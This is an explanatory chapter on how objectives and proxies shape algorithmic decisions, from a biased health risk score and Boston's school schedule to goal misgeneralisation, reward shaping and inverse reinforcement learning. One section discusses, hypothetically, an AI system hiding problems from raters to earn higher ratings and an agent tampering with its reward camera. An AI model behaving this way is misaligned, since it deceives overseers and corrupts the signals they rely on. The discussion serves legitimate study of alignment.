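While researchers were still testing the AI Clinician on old hospital records, American health systems were already using another kind of algorithm to decide which patients got extra help. It gave each patient a risk score, and patients with high scores could join a care management programme, which offers closer attention to people with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so the score also affected who went without. According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, one such algorithm guides care for more than 70 million people.

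Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Equal cost, unequal illness

The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which health systems used as a proxy for how much care the patient needed, much as points stood in for winning in the boat race. Sick people use more care, and insurance claims already record the spending, but spending also depends on how easily people can get care. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that Black patients used fewer services even when they had insurance, possibly because of obstacles to access or distrust of the health system. That distrust has historical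 grounds, such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers deliberately left Black men with syphilis untreated.

In this invented example, a programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000 a year. One group of patients gets all the care it needs, and another gets only 70% of it. A patient in the first group qualifies by needing more than $10,000 worth of care a year, while a patient in the second group must need more than about $14,300 worth. Two patients can therefore have the same predicted cost when one needs 43% more care than the other, even though both predictions are correct.

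A better forecast of cost would not solve this problem, and more data could make it worse. Suppose engineers give the program the distance from each patient's home to the nearest clinic. If people who live far away make fewer visits, their scores will fall no matter how ill they are, and the program will predict cost more accurately.

Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve the problem either, because the bias can arise without it, as *Introducing the Team Card* points out. This also makes the bias hard to notice. A doctor who sees a low score can't tell whether the patient is healthy or has received too little care.

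### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. They also tried changing what the program predicted. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, switching from spending to a more direct measure of medical need made the predictions more accurate and fairer. Because this came close to changing only the objective, it is good evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap.

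*Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to the choice between cutting spending and widening access to care. Predicted cost is a poor guide to savings, even for a health system that ran the programme to save money. A patient who needs an expensive operation will cost a lot with or without extra help, so the health system should predict how much of each patient's cost the extra help would prevent.

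A more recent review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, repeats the original researchers' caution that the figures of 17.7% and 46.5% may not apply elsewhere, because they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The review also suggests that the formula was not the only cause of the failure. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access to care would affect a prediction of cost, and ethics staff may not have known how to check the scores for racial differences.

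### Planning Boston's buses and school hours together

Boston's school district, by contrast, announced its goals in advance, but many families still rejected the result. The district spends more than 10% of its $1 billion budget on transport. It staggers school hours so that one bus can serve schools that start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. Most of these times had not changed since 1990. About 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although research links early starts to poor sleep and worse health in teenagers. Elementary schools also tended to start later in wealthier neighbourhoods.

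In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition to redesign the system. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes how the team planned the bus routes first. For each school, their program assigned students to stops and linked the stops into trips. It kept several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides, and chose one set per school to minimise the number of buses across the district. In simulated districts, having two sets to choose from for each school reduced the number of buses by about 20%, because the best routes for one school can make it harder to reuse its buses at another.

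The program's routes needed 530 buses to serve Boston, compared with 650 for the routes staff had planned by hand. The district removed 50 buses in the first year and saved about $5 million.

Changing the school hours could save more, but there were far too many combinations to plan the routes for each one. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore used a proxy for the cost of the buses. It gives each pair of trips a number based on the time between the end of one and the start of the other:

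c = (time between trips) / T − 1

T is the longest gap at which using the same bus is still worthwhile. The formula applies if one bus can make both trips and the gap is shorter than T. Otherwise c is 0. Two trips that follow each other immediately get −1, the best possible value. The sum of c over all pairs estimates how well a set of school hours lets the district reuse buses.

This proxy was also flawed because, on its own, it favoured mid-morning hours, which increased the number of buses. The team therefore added a term that rewards spreading the hours out. They could then check the proxy by planning full routes for the chosen hours and counting the buses.

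To choose school hours, the program starts with any set of times and picks a few schools at random. It finds the best times for those schools while keeping the others fixed, then repeats this with other schools until it finds no further improvement. When the main goal was to use fewer buses, it found hours for Boston that needed only 450.

### Four goals and their weights

From 2016 the district consulted families and staff about what they wanted from a new schedule. Four main goals emerged:

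- more high school students should start after 8:00
- fewer elementary students should finish after 4:00
- schools with many special education students should get priority
- savings on transport should go to classrooms

The district also wanted to meet these goals fairly across the city. The program combined the goals into one number to minimise:

total = η₁C₁ + η₂C₂ + … + ηₖCₖ

Each C measures how badly a set of school hours does on one goal, and each η (eta) is the weight the district gave that goal. Bertsimas and colleagues publish the formula but not the numerical weights. They explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. The district compared scenarios and chose one, so officials could set priorities by looking at results as well as by choosing numbers.

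The chosen schedule would have reduced the share of high school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues estimated that it would free up to $18 million for classrooms, while the law professor Ellen Goodman puts the savings at up to $15 million in her essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). WBUR, a Boston radio station, reported in 2017 that 105 of the 125 schools would get new hours.

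The district had surveyed parents and staff, who rated each start time from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. Their preferences varied widely, even within a single school. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district decided to pursue broader goals, and families' satisfaction with their hours was not one of the four it chose.

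### What the objective left out

The School Committee approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, as the Jamaica Plain Gazette reported. Some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and families with children at different schools might have had to follow three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew it on 22 December.

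The objective included what the district spent on buses, but not what families would spend to adapt. GBH (2017), a Boston broadcaster, reported parents' complaint that they would have to pay for more after-school care if schools let out earlier. If a child needed two more hours of care on 180 school days, at $10 an hour, the family would pay $3,600 more a year. For 5,000 such children, the added expense would cancel out savings of $18 million. Some families would save on care before school, but the objective didn't include that either.

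The survey couldn't fill this gap because respondents rated start times, not the difficulty of changing from one time to another or of having two children on different schedules.

The plan moved so many schools even though Bertsimas and colleagues had explored "limiting change" as a goal with the district. Their formula could include a penalty for moving a school away from its current hours. *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that administrators told the School Committee that other goals had taken priority over minimising change.

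A simplified calculation shows how much that decision could matter. Add the percentage of high school students who start early to the percentage of elementary students who finish late, then add w times the percentage of schools that move. The lowest total wins. The weights and the middle plan are invented, and the calculation ignores the buses:

| Plan | High school students starting before 8:00 | Elementary students finishing after 4:00 | Schools moved | Total if w = 0 | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
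|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hours | 74% | 33% | 0% | 107 | 107 | 107 |
| Middle plan | 30% | 22% | 40% | 52 | 92 | 132 |
| Boston's plan | 6% | 15% | 84% | 21 | 105 | 189 |

Boston's plan is best if change doesn't matter, the middle plan is best at w = 1, and the existing hours are best at w = 2. People who agree on the facts can still prefer different options.

A penalty could also grow with the square of the change in each school's start time. Moving one school by two hours would then count as much as moving 16 schools by half an hour. The program would tend to avoid large changes, such as 9:30 to 7:15, even if it still moved many schools by a little.

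Some families objected because the plan seemed to contradict its own goals. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools like the Henderson, which had high school students and medically fragile students, but WBUR reported that the new plan had it opening much earlier. Giving a goal more weight makes a bad result less likely, but enough savings elsewhere can still outweigh that goal. To guarantee certain hours for these schools, the district needed a fixed limit that no savings could override.

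### The dispute over fairness

At a meeting about the new hours, Chang said the district had tried to make the most equitable decisions for the whole school system. The Regulatory Review reports from the district's analysis that about 54% of students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular time. Under the old hours, 39% of White students did. *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times*, from the parents' group QUEST, cites the same analysis as evidence that families of every race would lose these start times. The two interpretations can't both be right if they cover the same students.

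Even if the new hours were equally good for every group, some groups might find it harder to change to them. Bertsimas and colleagues measure equity by comparing how good the hours are, on average, for two groups of schools. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice opposed the plan because poorer families have less flexibility and would find it harder to adjust. A schedule can therefore do well on the equity measure and still burden poorer families more, and giving that measure more weight won't correct this.

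The developers thought the protests misrepresented public opinion. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all White, although White families made up only about 15% of the district. Ito, then at MIT, had co-signed a newspaper article that blamed school officials' choices rather than the algorithm. After meeting the developers, he concluded that most people would have been better off under the plan, and that parents might have accepted it if they had understood its goals. He also wrote that the team could have added limits to prevent extreme cases, such as schools finishing at 1:30.

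Bertsimas explained the opposition similarly. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," he told an audience, according to K-12 Dive. But he and his colleagues called the families' concerns legitimate and said the formula could include those concerns as further goals.

In the letter published in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, Chang defended the goals but admitted that the plan had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He promised to consult more people and develop another schedule. The district kept the new bus routes.

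It is hard to know whether a better explanation would have saved the plan. The district had already reached about 10,000 people through 17 meetings and other efforts. But according to The Regulatory Review, it hadn't made clear how the plan would change individual students' hours, and families couldn't try other settings themselves. Parents could support later high school starts without realising that their own six-year-old would have to be at school by 7:15.

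### Trying other schedules in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian of Yale on new hours for San Francisco's 133 public schools. According to a December 2025 account from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, they used a simpler estimate of bus costs than they had in Boston, which cut the time needed to produce a schedule from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. District staff could then tick requirements in a spreadsheet, see the best schedules that met them, and change their minds.

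The staff could now see what their priorities would lead to before settling them all. They chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, and saved nearly $5.5 million a year. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved of the change.

San Francisco differed from Boston in other ways too, so the spreadsheet may not fully explain the different outcomes. A new state law required later starts for older students, and the district planned the change while schools were teaching online because of the pandemic. Families may find a new schedule easier to accept when the law requires it and their old routine has already stopped.

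*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded. It uses San Francisco's scheduling problem to study how language-model agents could help people explore the choices in conversation. A parent could ask such a system how many other schools would have to change their start times if one school started no earlier than 8:30. The system would still need a weight for each family's request.

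### A wrong proxy and a disputed weighting

Health systems could correct the risk score without first settling a disagreement about values, as long as they agreed that extra help should go to the sickest patients. They could then use records of illness to show that choosing patients by cost selected the wrong people. Some patients would lose their places, but the programme's purpose would justify the change.

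Boston had no similar test for its weights. Counting buses can show whether a schedule saves money, but not how many teenagers would need to get more sleep to justify one young child starting school at 7:15. Better data on childcare costs would have made the objective more complete, but parents who agreed on every figure could still have preferred different schedules.

Boston parents could spot a problem with the new school hours as soon as the district published them, but patients who missed a place in the care programme had no way of knowing that healthier people had got in. That pattern appears only when someone compares many patients' records. Public anger is therefore a poor guide to how badly an objective serves its purpose.

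Boston could have learned more about why its plan failed by running the program again with a strong penalty for large changes in school hours and showing families the result. If most opponents had accepted the new schedule, the main problem would have been that the original program lacked this penalty. If they had still rejected it, the district would have had stronger evidence that they disagreed with its priorities.

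## When the objective is not the explanation

Anyone who wanted to know why Boston's program moved so many schools could look up the goals in its formula. Observers often have no formula to read, so they infer a system's objective from its behaviour. Different behaviour doesn't prove that two systems have different objectives, because learners with the same objective can settle on different strategies. Learners with different objectives can also settle on the same strategy.

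### One reward, three strategies

Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, studied a game in which cooperation ought to be easy. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or refuse. A player's own reward is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Player refuses | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating earns a point more than refusing, whatever the partner does. In a repeated game, however, a choice can also affect what the partner does next. Komatsu looked for equilibria in which both players follow the same rule and remember only the previous round. With a discount factor of 0.95, there are three:

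- always cooperate
- cooperate if both players made the same choice last round, and otherwise refuse
- cooperate only if both players refused last round

Two players who cooperate only after a joint refusal alternate between cooperating together and refusing together. They average 1.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating, yet neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who cooperates while the partner refuses gets 1 point instead of 0, but the partner then refuses again, which delays the next 3-point round.

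Komatsu then had pairs of programs learn the game by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. The rewards never changed. Komatsu varied only the estimates that the programs started with and how often they acted at random early in training, and ran 1,000 pairs of each version:

| Starting estimates favour | Random moves at the start | Both always cooperate | Both cooperate after matching choices | Both cooperate only after joint refusal |
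|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| matching choices | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| joint refusal | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | 2% | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| matching choices | 2% | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| joint refusal | 2% | 0 | 7 | 993 |

The counts leave out pairs whose members learned different strategies. Komatsu's likely explanation for the top three rows is that a partner that moves at random ignores the past, so cooperating is always best against it. When random moves are rare, each program learns from a partner that is already following a pattern, and that pattern can depend on the starting estimates.

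Someone watching a pair alternate between 3 points and 0 might conclude that the programs had an objective besides points. Komatsu warns that in a more complicated game it would be hard to tell whether frequent refusals were a learned strategy or a sign that the learning had gone wrong.

### A strategy left over from an earlier reward

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, deliberately steered agents towards equilibria that ordinary training misses. Their simplest example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare. With one of the sets of payoffs they tested, a hunter's own reward is:

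| | Partner hunts the stag | Partner hunts the hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter hunts the stag | 4 | −20 |
| Hunter hunts the hare | 3 | 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt the hare. But the stag is worth the risk only if the partner is more than about 95% likely to hunt it too. Tang and colleagues analysed policy gradient learning, which changes a policy in small steps that raise its expected reward. They proved that hunters who start from random strategies have at most a 9% chance of ending up with the stag. If hunting the stag alone loses 100 instead of 20, the limit is 2%.

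To solve this, Tang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on randomly altered payoffs, tested the resulting strategies in the original game and kept the best. If each altered payoff is a random number between −1 and 1, every attempt has at least a 40% chance of finding the stag equilibrium, so ten attempts find it more than 99% of the time. Since hunting the stag together is also an equilibrium of the original game, neither agent can gain by abandoning it alone when the original payoffs return.

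The method also worked in a simplified two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller cells. In one setup, an agent earned reward for any mass it ate and lost nothing for mass that another agent ate. Agents trained only with this reward earned 3.3 on average and hunted separately. Tang and colleagues trained other agents without the reward for eating each other, then restored it and continued training. These agents earned 8.9 and cooperated about twice a game.

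They also ate parts of each other more than twice as often as the agents that hunted separately did. This was a form of cooperation, though it looks like aggression. One agent would split itself and let the other eat a piece, and later they would swap roles. Because only eating earned reward, both could gain by passing the same mass back and forth.

Both groups of agents finished training on the same reward, so the final reward code does not explain why they played differently. An earlier objective could still explain it, because the more successful agents had first trained on a different reward. An earlier objective cannot explain the differences between Komatsu's programs, whose rewards were identical from start to finish.

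### A goal that coincided with the reward

An agent can also learn from a correct reward and then pursue a different goal in a new situation. Hubinger and colleagues had described this hypothetically with their maze of red doors. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first demonstrations in trained agents.

Researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as though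 it had a different goal.

The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going right earned the same reward as going for the coin in every training level, and was probably easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Two agents with the same reward could therefore behave differently because of where the coin was in a few levels.

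Another agent had to collect keys to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening the chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where keys were always worth collecting. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

Later work confirmed the CoinRun result and showed how much it depends on the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent learned to reach coins anywhere in a level if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20%. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports an agent that got a moved coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% in which an agent that ignored the coin would have hit it by accident.

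A few training examples that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy are not always enough to change what a system learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. The share needed was similar in a version of the keys and chests game, but only 1% in a third game. Rare examples have little effect partly because ignoring them loses little reward. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of 100, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most about 1% of the reward it could earn.

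Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the agent's score in a maze and the best possible score there. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods give it more of those mazes. With them, 1% was enough in the cheese game. But in the keys and chests game, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training. That method estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past attempts, and the agent had rarely done well in the mazes that mattered.

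### Rewards that differ on paper

Different objectives can lead to the same behaviour because the agent fails to learn. In Muszyński and colleagues' Pong experiment, agents trained on four of the eight rewards failed to learn, and all played in much the same losing way.

Different rewards can lead to identical behavior, even in perfect learners. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, as in the game of Catch, doesn't change the best policy, though it can prevent a real learner from finding it.

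Adding reward is riskier. In lecture slides on reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide a learner, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that earned extra reward for riding towards its goal. Its designers didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. In a simplified version, each step costs 1 point and each step towards the goal earns 3 extra. A step towards the goal therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can repeat the pair forever and gain 1 point each time.

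Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of added reward never changes the best policy. The designer chooses a potential, Φ (phi), which gives every situation a number, such as a higher one for being closer to the goal. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, suppose that the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ₊₁. Its extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to:

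[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γⁿ[γΦ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(sₙ)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last, so the whole sum collapses like a telescope to:

γⁿ⁺¹Φ(sₙ₊₁) − Φ(s₀)

If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of the final situation to 0, which removes the first term. In a task with no end, that term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it depends on where the agent starts rather than on what it does. For every policy π:

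new V(π) = old V(π) − Φ(s₀)

Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal also subtracts 3 points for each step away. Going forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added the potential.

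The effect of such a reward depends on whether the designer adds it to the original reward or uses it as a replacement. When γ is 1, the step-to-step change in the StarCraft agents' running score is already a difference between two potentials. But the researchers used that change instead of the reward for winning. If they had added it to the reward for winning in the form above, and set the potential to 0 at the end of the game, the best policy would still have been the one best for winning.

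Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any added reward without this form can make the best policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their theorem to every change that leaves the best policies the same.

The theorem covers the best policy, but an agent may never find it, and shaping can change how the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential has the same effect on a Q-learner as raising its starting estimates by that potential. Komatsu found that starting estimates can determine which equilibrium two learners reach, so shaping might too, even though it leaves the equilibria unchanged. Shaping could not reproduce Komatsu's biased starting estimates exactly, because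 a potential raises the estimates for every action in a situation equally, while Komatsu raised the estimate for one action above the other.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inferring an objective from behaviour is difficult even if the system never makes a mistake. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. For a reward to belong to the set, following the policy must, in every situation, give at least as much expected total reward as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy.

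Each comparison rules out some rewards but leaves many others. A traveller who always turns left at a fork shows only that left is worth at least as much to her as right. Left could be worth 10 points and right 9, or left 10 and right −1,000. Martin tells students in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward explains any policy, because no action can do better than another.

Some of this uncertainty is harmless. If one reward is always five times another, the same actions are best under both, so we can predict the system without choosing between them. The choice does matter for "get the coin" and "go right", which lead to the same behavior in the training levels but different behavior elsewhere. We could tell which goal the system had learned by moving the coin, but not by watching more of the same levels.

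Real systems also make mistakes, which makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a way of pursuing it, which may include errors. Almost any goal can then fit any behaviour, given the right errors. When AlphaGo gave up two points late in a game it was winning, at least four explanations would fit:

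| Goal | How AlphaGo pursues it |
|---|---|
| score as many points as possible | carelessly |
| win the game | competently |
| lose the game | so badly that it does the opposite of what it should |
| none | it follows a fixed rule |

Commentators who called these moves mistakes had chosen the explanation in the top row. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to find the right one. An explanation combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and the two together must produce the observed behaviour, so they contain at least as much information as a bare rule for that behaviour. An absurd explanation can consist of that rule and a short addition, such as "the goal is to follow this rule", which makes it almost as simple as any explanation can be. A sensible explanation may be more complicated.

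They conclude that an observer has to assume something about which actions are errors, because behaviour alone doesn't show this. DeepMind published AlphaGo's reward, so people can use it to judge which moves were errors. Observers have much less information about a person, or about a language model whose training is secret.

### Does the inferred goal predict anything new?

Explaining an agent's behaviour by its goal is circular if the behaviour is the only evidence for the goal. For example, saying that the CoinRun agent ran past the coin because its goal was to go right only renames the behaviour, unless there is other evidence for that goal. The same objection applies to the idea that GPT-5.2 held back in the nuclear games because its objective favoured restraint.

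A goal inferred from some cases can still be informative if it predicts others. Langosco and colleagues thought the CoinRun agent might have learned either to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to that wall. Both goals lead to the same moves in an ordinary level, so the researchers built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should stop there or come back. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

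The keys and chests agent provided a less deliberate test. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, where the agent can't pick them up. The agent sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach them. This would not help it open chests, but one might expect it from an agent that had learned to go after anything that looked like a key.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether it is worthwhile to describe an agent's behaviour by a goal. In a small grid, they compared how well a range of possible goals and a range of fixed rules without goals fitted an agent's path. The method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it headed to the place where its target used to be, but only 7% for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place. The method separates a wrong goal from incompetence, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical outside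 small grids.

A successful prediction doesn't prove that the goal exists as a separate part of the system. "Go right" could describe hundreds of small habits in the network that happen to push the agent in the same direction. The description still helps predict what the agent will do when the wall is missing, but it is less useful to an engineer who wants to change the behaviour and needs to know which habits to correct.

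### Is reward the agent's goal?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is not, by default, an agent's goal. On his account, reward changes the agent during training by strengthening whatever computations led up to it, and the agent need not pursue reward or even represent it.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does and consider pressing it. But training has strengthened only its interest in rubbish, so it has no obvious reason to press the button. Turner claims only that training an agent with reward doesn't guarantee that it will come to seek reward.

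One reply is that training may favour agents that do seek reward. Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI safety, argued in an essay the same year that people who rate an AI system's work will sometimes make mistakes. If raters give a higher score to a report that hides a problem than to one that admits it, a system that aims for high ratings will hide the problem and earn more reward than one that aims to do what its raters really want. Over many such cases, training should strengthen the aim of getting high ratings. But on Turner's account, this can happen only if that aim already influences some of the system's actions, because training can't strengthen an aim that is never active.

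Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a different case in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They consider an agent that learns to predict its reward and plans how to get more of it. For example, a box might display a number for how well things are going, and a camera might read the number and pass it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience would fit both the theory that its reward is the number on the box and the theory that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. To test which is right, the agent could hold a card with a high number in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has a reason to keep the card there.

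These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of agent. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans for predicted reward, so reward is its target from the start. Turner's argument is strongest for a trained network that acts without planning. The CoinRun agent supports his argument, since it ignored many coins it could easily have reached. But that agent couldn't understand how its reward worked, so its behavior isn't evidence of what a more capable system would do once it understood. That depends on whether seeking reward ever influenced the system's actions in training and, if so, whether it earned more reward than the alternatives.

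### What an objective can still explain

When a system searches for the best action, as a route planner does, its objective is part of the calculation and can directly explain its choice. A Go program uses its objective less directly, because it scores moves with a learned prediction of who will win, and predictions can also misgeneralise. The CoinRun agent was trained alongside a critic, a second network that predicted future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. A program that used those predictions to search for moves would have headed for the wall, although its stated objective was the coin.

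A trained agent's reward explains which policies did well enough to survive training. It explains why the CoinRun agent avoids enemies, since an agent that died on the way never got the coin. But it doesn't explain why the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, because nothing in training penalised that. That behaviour comes from where the coins were during training and what was easy for the network to learn. The less the training data cover, the less the reward can explain. The AI Clinician's records, for example, included almost no very sick patients who had gone untreated.

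A difference in goals can explain why a language model behaves differently under two prompts if the prompts are otherwise the same. The cautious and bold pricing prompts don't meet that condition, because they shared a goal but gave different advice. The goal also cannot explain why two models behave differently under the same prompt, as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did when they had the chance to fix prices.

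## How to test whether the objective explains a surprising recommendation

Someone who gets a surprising recommendation can check in five steps whether the objective caused it:

1. Find the stated objective in the code, the reward or the prompt.
2. Use it to score both the recommendation and the option that the user expected.
3. Check for wrong inputs, thin data and a failed search for the best option.
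4. Change only the objective and run the system again.
5. Predict what the system will recommend in a new case, then try that case.

The quickest checks come first because scoring two options may take a few minutes, while changing the reward of a trained agent requires retraining it.

### Where to station an ambulance

In this invented example, a city has a new ambulance and two possible sites for it. A planning program recommends site A, but the manager expected site B. The program estimated travel times for 100 past calls. From site A, the ambulance would reach 90 calls in 6 minutes and the other 10 in 30 minutes. From site B, it would reach 70 calls in 6 minutes and the other 30 in 10 minutes. The manager doesn't understand why anyone would choose a site that leaves ten patients waiting half an hour.

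According to its settings, the program's objective is to reach as many calls as possible within 8 minutes. A reaches 90% of calls in that time and B reaches 70%, so A is the correct choice for this objective. The manager was thinking of the mean time, which is 8.4 minutes from A and 7.2 from B. If B had also reached more calls within 8 minutes, the stated objective could not have explained the recommendation.

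The inputs could still be wrong. Suppose the city measured travel times while roadworks had closed a bridge near B, and the 30 slower calls now take 7 minutes. B would then reach every call in time, and the program would recommend B under the same objective.

The sample could also be too small. A's mean time depends heavily on its ten long calls. With five instead of ten, it would be 7.2 minutes, the same as B's. If, in the long run, 5% of A's calls take half an hour, a sample of 100 will contain ten or more of them about 3% of the time. The manager should therefore look at more calls before relying on the difference in means.

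Next, the manager replaces the target with the mean time and runs the program on the same 100 calls. If it now recommends B, the choice of objective explains the earlier recommendation. If it still recommends A, something else must favour that site, such as a rule about rent that the manager had overlooked.

Finally, the manager changes the travel times and predicts the result under each objective:

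| Case | Within 8 minutes: A, B | Mean minutes: A, B | Best site for the target | Best site for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original times | 90%, 70% | 8.4, 7.2 | A | B |
| A's 30-minute calls take 60 | 90%, 70% | 11.4, 7.2 | A | B |
| B's 10-minute calls take 9 | 90%, 70% | 8.4, 6.9 | A | B |
| B's 10-minute calls take 8 | 90%, 100% | 8.4, 6.6 | B | B |

Doubling A's longest waits doesn't affect its target score, so a program that follows the target should still recommend A. One that also gave weight to long waits might switch to B. Cutting B's slower calls to 9 minutes shouldn't change the recommendation of a program that follows the target, but cutting them to 8 should make it switch to B. A program that chose A for its low rent would stay with A throughout, and one that minimised the mean would have recommended B from the start.

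Most objectives are harder to interpret than this one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked people to pick the reward functions that would lead to better policies. Those who saw only the reward functions chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. The average rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how closely each reward's ranking of behaviours matched a person's ranking. A user who has found the objective therefore still has to work out how it ranks the actual options.

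### Splitting the reward into parts

Many objectives add several terms together, and the total doesn't show which term decided a choice. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, trained agents to predict each type of reward separately:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent expects from taking action a in situation s, and each numbered Q is the part that comes from one type of reward. Subtracting each part for one action from the matching part for another shows which types of reward favor each action.

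Suppose the ambulance program had four terms, and A's advantage over B was +20 for calls within 8 minutes, +5 for rent, +2 for staff travel and −18 for long waits. A wins by 9 points. The 8-minute target alone outweighs the 18 points against A, while rent and staff travel together add only 7. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages a minimal sufficient explanation. Here it contains only the 8-minute target, and without that term B would win by 11.

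One experiment applied the method to Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also receives shaping rewards for actions such as slowing down and approaching the landing pad. Two of the three learning methods produced agents that landed safely, but the shaping rewards determined almost all of these agents' decisions. Even close to the pad, the crash penalty barely influenced whether they fired the main engine. An engineer who wanted to change how these agents landed should therefore look at the shaping rewards first.

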